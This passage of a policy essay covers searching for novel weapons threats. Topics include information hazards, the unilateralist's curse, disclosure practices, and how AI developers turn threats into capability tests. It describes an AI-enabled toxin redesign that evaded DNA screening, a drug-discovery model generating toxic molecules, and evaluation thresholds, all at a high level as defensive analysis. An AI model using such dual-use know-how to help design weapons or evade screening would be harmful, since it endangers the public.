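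The reviewers had a much easier task than a panel searching for unlisted threats, because Collins had published a specific claim. They could check it against known physics, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment. The reviewers were right, but DARPA was free to ignore them. An official who fears missing a decisive weapon may keep funding an unlikely one, because a few million dollars is little to spend if the sceptics turn out to be wrong. A search that produced dozens of such ideas would need a firmer rule for when to stop funding them.

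### Aircraft as weapons before September 2001

Using airliners as missiles required no new technology, and several people had thought of it years before the attacks of September 2001. In December 1994 hijackers of an Air France flight demanded far more fuel than they needed to reach Paris, and French officials suspected that they meant to crash the aircraft there or blow it up over the city. In 1995 a man under arrest in the Philippines told police about an idea to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the US Capitol. In 1999 a study by the Library of Congress's research division suggested that al-Qaeda suicide bombers might crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, CIA headquarters or the White House.

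The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, criticised a lack of imagination, but its findings suggest that officials' failure to follow up the ideas they had was a greater problem. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon or asked a red team to study this. It had therefore not worked out what signs to look for, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo that proposed checking flight schools for followers of Osama bin Laden. The managers it was addressed to did not see it until after the attacks.

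The warnings look clearer now than they did then, because officials also had reports about lorry bombs, hostage-taking and attacks on embassies, and the 1999 study discussed several other methods. Armoured cockpit doors on every airliner would have been expensive, and hijackers had usually wanted to bargain. But it would have cost very little to draw up a list of signs to watch for, as threatcasting workshops do.

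### Did specialists notice first?

| Case | Who first had the idea | Channel | Time before the capability existed | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Wells in fiction; Szilard in physics | Novel, secret patent, letter, memorandum | 31 years for Wells, 12 for Szilard, 5 for Frisch and Peierls | Yes: small committees at first, a large programme from 1942 |
| Misuse of protein design | Unclear; participants listed it in 2020 | Published horizon scan | Less than 5 years for the design tools; no known weapon | Voluntary commitments in 2024, with no clear link to the scan |
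| Mirror bacteria | Chemists in 1992; a funder's staff and Esvelt examined it from about 2019 | Letter, private conversations, article in *Science* | Probably 10 years or more after the 2024 warning | Yes: funders' pledges and calls for a moratorium |
| Hafnium bomb | Physicists; Collins's team made the main claim | Journal article | Never appeared | Yes: DARPA funded it despite sceptical reviews |
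| Airliners as missiles | Several people by 1994 | Police reports, novel, government study | None, because the aircraft already existed | Not in time |

The atomic bomb and nerve agents both fit the idea that specialists notice new kinds of weapon in their own work and that convened panels seldom do. A German chemist discovered nerve agents in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

The people closest to the work on mirror bacteria recommended it for funding, while a funder's biosecurity staff and a biologist from a neighbouring field began the serious investigation of its dangers. Frisch and Peierls were nuclear physicists, but they too were outside the main war work at their university, and Szilard had no laboratory post in 1933. In these cases, the people who pursued the idea knew enough science to understand it, had months to spend on it, and did not depend on the project's success. Many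 specialists lack that time or independence.

Time may be the most important difference between these investigations and a horizon scan. Relman needed about two years to accept the argument about mirror bacteria, whereas the 2020 panel discussed each issue for about ten minutes. If someone had proposed mirror bacteria to the panel, the other participants would have had little chance to judge an argument that depended on immunology, ecology and chemistry, and they could reasonably have given it a low score.

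Panels have sometimes spotted developments early, however. Wintle and colleagues mention a 2013 conservation scan that identified the use of gene editing against invasive species and disease carriers before it became prominent. A meeting can also prompt specialists to look at their own work differently. In 2022, a drug-discovery company reported that a conference invitation had led it to consider how its AI software might be misused.

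Asking who had an idea first also favours individuals over panels. Panel members usually bring issues from their own work, so some specialist had almost every idea on a panel's list before the panel met. It is fairer to ask whether the panel brought the idea to people who would otherwise have learned of it later.

Specialists also spend vastly more time on their subjects than panels do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 scientists each spend an hour a week thinking about where their field might lead. That is 520,000 hours a year. A panel of 38 people who each spend 40 hours on a scan contributes 1,520. Even if an hour on the panel were 100 times as likely to produce a new threat, the scientists would still find about 77% of them:

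520,000 / (520,000 + 100 × 1,520) ≈ 0.77

So specialists could find most new threats first even if panels searched much more efficiently. To compare the two, a funder would have to give panels and individual investigators similar amounts of money and count the threats each found.

### Hindsight and secrecy

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked. A physicist who worried in 1933 about a weapon that proved impossible is unlikely to appear in a history book, and the hafnium claim is well known only because the Pentagon spent money on it. The cases can't show how often specialists' warnings are right. That rate matters because if only two of 200 warnings are correct, a government that investigates them all will devote most of its effort to false alarms.

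Hindsight also makes the right warning easier to find. Anyone who searches old documents for warnings of aircraft attacks will find some, but a search for warnings of attacks on reservoirs or sports stadiums would find some too. To avoid this problem, a researcher could first choose weapons by a fixed rule, such as including every new kind that armed forces adopted between 1940 and 2000, and then look for the earliest warning about each. The researcher would also need a sample of warnings from the same period, chosen without knowing which came true.

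Secrecy could affect these conclusions more. The British government kept Szilard's patent secret until 1949, and the Allies learned about Germany's nerve agents only at the end of the war. A defence agency may have secretly listed mirror bacteria as a threat years before Adamala and colleagues published their warning in 2024. Secrecy probably makes government panels look worse than they are, but weapons laboratories also keep their own scientists' ideas secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

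The September 2001 case is unusual because the commission could demand secret documents. But it was investigating a failure, so it had little reason to look for threats that officials had foreseen and stopped. Governments could release their threat lists after 25 or 30 years, with any dangerous detail removed, so that researchers could count how many of the weapons that later appeared were on them.

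## How can experts look for dangerous ideas without spreading them?

A good list of new threats would help attackers as well as defenders. Someone who wants to cause mass harm has countless methods to consider, most of which would fail, so a panel that picks out the most promising ones saves that person much of the search. The panel's organisers therefore have to decide what to write down, whom to tell and when, usually before they know how dangerous an idea is.

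### Ideas, details and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes about thirty ways true information can do harm. Three matter most to experts looking for new weapon threats.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible can have the same effect, because others then know the effort is worth making. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public that an attacker might not have noticed or taken seriously.

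Organisers can reduce data hazards by removing technical details from a report, but this does little about idea hazards and almost nothing about attention hazards. A ranked list of threats can attract attention even if every item comes from a newspaper. Bostrom points out that when defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities more accurately, their conclusions may also become more useful to an adversary.

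Every government that might build a nuclear weapon already has the idea, so the secrets worth protecting are mostly details. With a new kind of weapon, attackers may not have the idea yet, and a one-sentence description from an expert exercise could give it to them. However, an idea that nobody knows how to carry out is much less useful to most attackers than a working design.

### What al-Qaeda noticed

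The best-known evidence of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included an April 1999 message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on chemical and biological weapons, and he wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make.

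The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that this may refer to William Cohen, then the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little of a biological agent could devastate Washington. George Tenet, a former CIA director, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both may have contributed. In either case the group learned from a public event, but American officials could not have kept the Tokyo attack quiet.

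The programme that followed had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the invasion began. So the warnings may have helped start a weapons programme, but the group lacked the skill, materials and time to produce a weapon. The same warnings would be more dangerous if AI could supply some of the missing skill.

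Al-Zawahiri's message also suggests which parts of a warning do the most harm. He was impressed by claims that the weapons were easy to make, very destructive and hard to defend against. Officials tend to stress the same points when they want money for defences. They could put more emphasis on the obstacles attackers face, although this might make the warning less persuasive to the people who approve budgets.

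### Signals between states

Large states employ scientists to look for possible weapons, so they don't need a television appearance to learn that one might exist. But they also watch what their rivals study. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. Japan learned from the treaty that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and this inspired it to develop its own.

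A search for new threats can send a similar signal. Officials who look for an enemy's possible wonder weapon may also want one themselves, as Mitre's recommendations show, and a rival can't easily tell which purpose matters more. The rival may start its own programme in response, and each side can then cite the other's research as a reason to continue.

Silence about an idea can be just as revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Bostrom describes the general problem: a rival who notices that someone is hiding an idea has a reason to think it worth pursuing.

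Bostrom also considers the case where a leading country's research leaks, its rivals copy the new weapon, and the country has to fight against its own inventions in a war. A country that is already far ahead may therefore be safer moving more slowly. It should be especially careful with weapons that would hurt it more than they would hurt its enemies. Bostrom's example is the United States, which depends heavily on electronics and so might choose not to pursue weapons that disable them.

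Governments can weaken these signals by making their foresight work routine. If an agency publishes a general threat review every two years and always leaves some matters out, a rival learns very little from one more omission, and much less than it would if the reviews stopped without explanation. States can also hold some exercises jointly, although no state is likely to share the ideas it considers most promising.

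### When does publication reduce the expected harm?

One way to decide whether to publish is to compare expected losses, meaning the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a panel discovers a weakness and thinks an attack on it would kill 100,000 people. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year.

Publication would give some attackers the idea, and the panel thinks this would raise the yearly chance of an attack to 0.15%. It would also let governments and companies prepare, so the net effect depends on how much those preparations reduce the damage.

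| Choice | Yearly chance of attack | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0.10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Publish, and defences halve the damage | 0.15% | 50,000 | 75 |
| Publish, and defences cut the damage by a fifth | 0.15% | 80,000 | 120 |
| Tell selected defenders, who cut the damage by 40% | 0.11% | 60,000 | 66 |

With these probabilities, publication lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the damage by more than a third, because 0.10/0.15 is two-thirds. Organisers often look for an option between publication and silence because, as the last row shows, sharing the idea with a small group of defenders may achieve most of the benefit while adding little to the risk.

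The table leaves out timing, which usually counts against publication. An attacker can read a paper on the day it appears, but a new vaccine or detector may take years to develop. Suppose the defence that halves the damage takes five years to build. For those five years, publication adds 50 expected deaths a year, or 250 in total. After that it prevents 25 a year, so it takes another ten years to offset the first 250.

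Publication can also make an attack less likely, an effect these numbers don't include. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria hoped to persuade others not to create them. Their warning was the main defence, and it could only work if many people heard it.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell 0.10% from 0.15%. The comparison is more useful for finding out why people disagree. A panel member who wants to publish should be able to name a defence, say who would build it and estimate roughly how much it would help. If no one can think of a defence or a preventive measure, there is little reason to publish. A member who wants secrecy should be able to say which attackers would learn something new.

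### Ten people with one secret

A panel can make a careful decision to keep an idea quiet, and one of its members can still publish it. Suppose that ten people know the idea, that publication would be a mistake and that each person has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If each acts on their own judgement, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 40%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, all the members are unbiased and want what is best for everyone, but the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. The problem gets worse as the group grows. With 38 members, as in the 2020 bioengineering panel, the chance would be about 86%.

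The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Members of a panel have heard the same arguments, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of wrongful publication would be 5%. The chance for most panels is probably between 5% and 40%, though discussion could also persuade a whole panel of something false.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, at first decided to tell nobody when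 he realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He changed his mind after war broke out, since the Germans were probably working on a bomb.

People who share a secret can avoid the problem by discussing their reasons before anyone acts. If they can't talk to one another, each can require a larger apparent benefit before publishing, because the person most tempted to publish has probably overestimated the benefit. In one version of the model, the right threshold is almost twice as high for four people as for two. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people should sometimes defer to the group even when they still disagree.

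Deference also has drawbacks. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection is strong for science and politics in general, but weaker for a weapon that could kill millions, since one bad disclosure could outweigh many good ones. A panel should also leave a lone expert free to keep arguing inside the group that a threat is real, which can protect dissent without letting every member publish.

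Organisers shouldn't respond by giving every member a veto, which would create the reverse problem. If publication would help and each of ten reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. A majority vote is much safer. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, the chance that six or more would be wrong would be about three in a million. They aren't independent, so the true chance is much higher, but a vote still prevents one unusual opinion from deciding the matter. Voting works only if the losing side accepts the result, so members should agree on the voting rule before they hear any dangerous ideas.

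### Three proposals from biotechnology

Lewis and colleagues argue that people who handle hazardous biological information should anticipate the hazard before the work begins, consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They developed these proposals for laboratory research, but organisers of a threat exercise could use them with few changes.

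Early decisions matter because attempts at secrecy tend to backfire once people know about a result. In 2011, two laboratories found ways to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals. A US government advisory board objected to full publication, and governments, the World Health Organization and professional bodies then met to discuss the issue. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute of this kind draws attention to the hazardous information and reveals to attackers which methods experts fear most. It can also reward scientists who want notoriety.

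Lewis and colleagues suggest several ways to recognise a hazard in advance. Information is more dangerous if it gives an attacker a significant ability not already available from public sources. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Information that replaces something scarce, such as money or expertise, also deserves extra care. A harmless result can become dangerous later if the equipment needed to use it becomes cheap. When experts are unsure, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it.

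The second proposal depends on who the likely attackers are. A sophisticated state can probably rediscover an easy idea, so keeping it secret mainly disadvantages defenders. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing it could be a serious mistake, because they might never have thought of it. Experts therefore have to consider particular groups of attackers, because a single rating such as "high risk" doesn't show how the danger differs between them.

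Lewis and colleagues compare the worst possible misuse of two discoveries. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to control mice reported that an altered mouse virus had killed vaccinated animals. The worst possible misuse was a human disease that resisted vaccination, which could threaten civilisation. In 2013, other scientists reported a new type of a well-known toxin. The worst case was only a new weapon of terror, because past weapons programmes had found it very hard to cause mass casualties with such toxins. Lewis and colleagues therefore think publishing the mouse study should have required a stronger justification, even though some experts believe it usefully showed that vaccines alone would not be enough.

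The toxin case also shows how caution can go wrong. Its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked, which meant fewer laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Wider access might have corrected the mistake sooner.

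The third proposal often leads to a compromise between full publication and full secrecy, such as checking who receives the information. But sometimes publishing and withholding each increase a different threat. Publishing the bird flu results could help someone who wanted to start a pandemic, while withholding them could make it harder for health authorities to notice a natural strain becoming more dangerous.

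A threat exercise is meant to produce dangerous ideas, but its organizers can settle many questions about handling them before the first meeting. They can decide who will take notes, where the notes will go and what a participant should do with an idea that seems too dangerous to tell the whole group.

### Working practices

Organisers can combine several practices, and most of them protect against only part of the problem.

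| Practice | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attribution | Participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it | The idea can still spread |
| General wording | A report describes the danger but not how to cause it | Defenders may learn too little to act |
| Withheld citations | A report gives no references to hazardous sources | Readers can't check its claims |
| Review before release | Independent experts look for hazards in a draft or plan | It takes time, and the reviewers learn the secret |
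| Access by tier | Approved readers receive more detail than the public | Somebody has to judge who is trustworthy |
| Classification | Only people with security clearance may see the material | Many of the best experts have no clearance |

The Chatham House Rule, the most common form of non-attribution, lets participants use what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it. This encourages officials and company staff to speak honestly, which is valuable in a search for unfamiliar threats. But the rule expressly allows participants to repeat a dangerous idea outside the room, although people sometimes mistake non-attribution for secrecy. Organisers who want to prevent this need a separate confidentiality agreement.

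Describing threats in general terms is the easiest way to avoid spreading dangerous details, and it suits most published threat lists. A government can prepare for "attacks on systems that control water" without reading instructions for carrying one out. General descriptions are less useful when defenders need to fix a specific flaw, because they have to know what the flaw is. In that case, organisers can write two versions, a general one for the public and a detailed one for the people responsible for the system.

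In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the biologist Kevin Esvelt withheld citations from a paragraph about dangerous information already on the internet, and told readers that this was deliberate. He reasoned that each extra link does little harm by itself, but thousands make the most dangerous details easy for everyone to find. Withholding citations probably protects less now than it did in 2018, because an AI model with a search tool can find many sources without a link. It also leaves ordinary readers without a way to check whether the author is right.

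Esvelt puts more weight on early review. Scientists usually hide their plans from competitors, so nobody can suggest a safer experiment until the work is finished. He recommends that experts from several fields review some of the riskiest plans in confidence before anyone starts. Before publishing on gene drives in 2014, Esvelt and his colleagues consulted such experts, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly, is easy to detect and can be overwritten. The team then published and called for openness. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants also suggested assessing risks early, along with tiered oversight and better publication standards.

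Delaying a model's release can give reviewers time to work, though the delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that developers should hold back AI models for biology while independent experts look for hazards. They mention that Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release while selected defenders used it to find software flaws.

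Esvelt also describes a way to limit what each insider knows. In a proposed system for checking orders of synthetic DNA, each expert could add items to a list of dangerous sequences without seeing what the others had added, so no single expert could leak the whole list. A threat panel could collect its most sensitive suggestions in the same way, but its members would lose the discussion that helps them correct and combine ideas, so this might be worth doing for only a few items. Asking an AI model for suggestions creates another place where the ideas might leak.

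### Who should see which data?

Tiered access has attracted the most attention since 2025, mainly because of AI models that learn from biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with stricter controls on the types of pathogen data that could do more to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for controlling certain biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). They would restrict only the small portion of data that materially increases the risk of misuse and keep the rest open.

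Others would tier access to the software. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a report in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, proposes setting access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. Jaime Yassif of NTI rejects an all-or-nothing approach to data but says nobody has settled whether controls need to cover only human pathogens or a much wider range of biology.

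Experts can assign data on a known pathogen to an access tier because they know what the pathogen does, but they may put the data behind an unlisted weapon in the most open tier because nobody has yet recognised the danger. Tiers therefore protect the results of a threat search much better than they protect against the threats it misses. Any system of tiers also needs a fast way to make exceptions, because defenders in a new outbreak need data on the pathogen within days, when its potential for misuse may also be greatest.

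### An invitation from a Swiss laboratory

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers of the 2021 meeting asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to discuss how AI in its field could be misused. The company's scientists had spent decades trying to make drugs safer and had not considered the question before.

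Scientists adapted their company's drug-design software to look for toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands that it predicted would be toxic. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. Nobody made any of the molecules. The scientists published the result in 2022 as a warning but left out details of the method, which they had shown to the journal's reviewers. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

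*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, fairly says that the scientists showed someone could easily turn a tool for designing medicines to a harmful purpose, but did not show that any particular new molecule was as toxic as the software predicted. How likely an attacker would be to succeed in making, storing and using one is a separate question. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This agrees with the argument that an attacker with a working weapon has little reason to try an untested one. The molecules would also belong to a known kind of weapon, so even one that worked would be a novel threat only in the looser sense.

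The scientists reduced the data hazard by withholding details. They accepted the idea and attention hazards, which the publicity increased, but other companies learned about a risk that their own staff might also have overlooked. The scientists recommended restricted access to some models, better ethical training and a way to report suspicious work. Nobody has counted how many companies adopted such measures or how many attackers took an interest, so it is unclear whether publication reduced the expected harm.

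The invitation was an easy and effective way to search for threats. The organisers asked specialists a specific question about their own work and gave them time to think before the meeting. A foresight unit could send the same question to fifty companies, but if all fifty answered with a demonstration, there would be fifty sets of hazardous results on company computers with varying security. It would be safer to ask for a written outline first and let reviewers decide whether anyone needs to run the experiment.

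### Microsoft and the companies that make DNA

Microsoft's project on protein design began similarly but was disclosed differently. In late 2023, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are ordering something dangerous. Horvitz wondered whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that this software would no longer recognise it.

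Computer tests showed that it could, with the screening software then in use. Horvitz and his colleagues treated the result as security researchers treat a "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. They told the people who could fix it and kept it from everyone else. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve screening. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use.

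The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the team considered anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours already close enough to the problem to be worth including. This rule is sensible when few people have such skill, but as AI tools spread, it could include thousands of people, which would be too many to keep a secret.

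Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team chose tiered access. Anyone may read the paper, but researchers who want the sensitive data or software must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. They give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

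Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the system running. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Many access schemes neglect these details, although a secret may still need protection after the organisation holding it has closed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

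These accounts come from the company that ran the project and give no figures on how many researchers have applied, how long they waited or how many the committee refused. The redesigned proteins also existed only on computers, so the tests did not show how many would still be toxic. Even so, the project is a good example of a search that found a specific weakness and led to a repair before the weakness became public.

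The conditions were unusually favourable because there were few defenders, they were easy to identify, and they could update their software in months. The scientists who worried about mirror bacteria also briefed governments before publishing, but they had no fix to distribute. The drug-discovery company was in between, because it could warn other developers but had no simple fix to send them. Before choosing how to disclose a danger, organisers need to know whether a particular group can remove the weakness. If one can, a confidential warning is usually best. If the only remedy is for thousands of scientists to behave differently, they will eventually have to hear about the danger.

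### The costs of secrecy

One clear advantage of secrecy is that organisers can reverse it. They can publish withheld material later, but nobody can take it back once it is on the open web, as Axios notes of high-risk biological data. This favours sharing ideas with a small circle first when the danger is uncertain. It doesn't justify keeping everything secret permanently, because the drawbacks of secrecy grow with time.

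Secrecy excludes people who could help. A secret panel on mirror bacteria, for example, might have had nobody from two or three of the fields that the argument depended on. Secrecy also makes it harder to find sceptics, so a mistaken idea in a secret programme may keep its funding for longer. Outside physicists could test the hafnium claim because it was public.

Secrecy can also delay defences, as it may have done with the new toxin. Lewis and colleagues mention the argument that censorship drives worrying research underground, and point out that well-meaning scientists who don't know about a hazard may create it by accident. The Australian government used this argument to support publishing the mouse experiment.

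Insiders may also defend secrecy for their own benefit. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives people status and power in a security bureaucracy, so they naturally come to see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz also claimed that, at least in peacetime, a country that was open about its technology would become militarily stronger even if its rivals were not. This is more plausible for general research, where many people can find errors and build on one another's work, than for a blueprint, which an enemy can use immediately.

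Another disadvantage of secret lists is that outsiders cannot score them. Organisers can learn from the mistakes researchers have found in public forecasts, but a secret panel can repeat those mistakes for decades. Its sponsors may assume it knows more than public panels because it has access to intelligence.

Organisers could have a list of threats scored without revealing it. They could seal the list and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Ten years later, reviewers with security clearance could check the list against events and publish only how many threats it contained, how many appeared and how many important ones it missed. The items could stay secret for as long as necessary. The panel would have to write entries precise enough to grade and include some threats that could plausibly appear within ten years.

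The restriction on each withheld item could also expire after a set period, perhaps three years. The organisers would then publish a general description of the item unless reviewers voted to renew the restriction. To renew it, the reviewers would have to give a current reason for secrecy, such as a defence that still isn't ready. Without an expiry date, officials have an incentive to keep items secret, because they would take all the blame if a release went wrong but would probably never hear about harm caused by secrecy.

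## How do newly identified threats enter the testing of AI models?

After a panel names a threat and its organisers decide to share it, an evaluator still has to turn it into a task before it can be used to test an AI model. Developers mostly decide for themselves which threats merit a task.

### From idea to threshold

Suppose a workshop suggests that someone could use AI to corrupt weather forecasts so that ships sail into storms.

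When a newly identified threat is too vague to test, evaluators need to specify an attacker, a weakness, a harm and a role for AI. For example, they might choose a criminal group that has broken into a weather forecasting service and wants to alter its forecasts unnoticed, with an AI model supplying the meteorological knowledge the group lacks.

Specialists then judge whether this is plausible. A meteorologist might point out that forecasters compare several computer models with fresh observations, so they would notice a large error but might miss a small one. A security specialist would ask whether the criminals could do the same without AI. The four factors that the National Academies proposed in 2018 would suit this step.

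If the threat still looks serious, evaluators need tasks that a model can attempt safely. They can't let a model tamper with a real service, so they build a mock one with invented data and ask the model to change a forecast without setting off its checks. In biology, they mostly rely on written questions and harmless laboratory work. A model may do well on these substitutes and badly in reality, or the reverse.

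The evaluators also have to decide in advance which score would call for action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive studies. The company's leaders make the final decision.

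The number of attempts matters as well. If a model can corrupt the mock forecast in 5% of attempts, and evaluators try 20 times, there is a 36% chance that they never see it succeed:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

### Vague threats and secret ones

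The warning about a wonder weapon would not get past the description stage, because it gives no route to harm that an evaluator could turn into a task. Someone would have to break it into specific guesses, such as that a model could find flaws in a certain kind of military network.

Other threats are clear enough but don't depend on one model's abilities. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) worry that AI could convince a leader in a nuclear crisis that there is a brief advantage to seize. They argue that the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may influence. An evaluator who questions a model in isolation would miss this. A crisis game in which officials use the model would be a better test, though slower.

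When the details of a threat are secret, the people who could write a test for it may not be allowed to know enough. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In 2023 OpenAI tracked nuclear risks together with chemical and biological ones. In 2025 it moved nuclear risks from the group it measures most closely to a list of subjects for further research, although few threats are better known or more severe. It said that "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified context" and also cited physical obstacles, such as the need for nuclear material.

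Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies lack classified intelligence about who wants which weapons, while governments lack detailed knowledge of the models and of suspicious behaviour by users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which security-cleared staff from companies and governments work together.

Anthropic described a partial solution in 2025. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, gave the company a list of warning signs without the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separated harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This works when a government already understands the weapon, but there may be no office that knows the warning signs for a new kind of weapon.

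### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI has made the most explicit attempt to find threats missing from its own list. In October 2023 it announced a public contest and asked entrants to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to its models, and to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and could be catastrophic. It offered up to ten of the best entries $25,000 in credits for using its models, and said it would publish novel ideas.

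It does not appear to have published the winning ideas, the number of entries, or any resulting changes to its tests. It may have kept dangerous suggestions private for good reason, and some may have influenced its internal work. But outsiders can't learn from the contest whether an open call finds threats that specialists miss. Publishing even a count of the new ideas would have helped answer that question.

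OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, while the contest was still open, so the full results can't have shaped the framework's first list of risks. OpenAI called that list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual process to identify "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". Its Preparedness team had to watch for such risks, make the case for adding them, and send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board.

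A sample scorecard in the same document has a row for "unknown unknowns", with the risk marked "low". The ratings were only illustrative, but it is hard to see how anyone could fill in that row, since nobody can measure a risk they haven't identified.

The 2025 version has no separate section on unknown risks. Instead, OpenAI gives five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

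- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** the same attacker could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
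- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

These criteria make OpenAI's choices easier to check, but they also favour threats that people already understand. A newly named weapon would often fail the measurability criterion because nobody would have written a test for it yet. OpenAI can then make it a "research category", which commits the company to work on a threat model and better tests. That is sensible for a threat that is only partly understood, but somebody still has to bring it to OpenAI's attention, and the company decides whether to accept it.

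OpenAI allows for novelty within the categories it tracks. A model reaches the "critical" level if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This covers new weapons of a known kind, but OpenAI has no level for a new kind of weapon outside biology, chemistry and computing.

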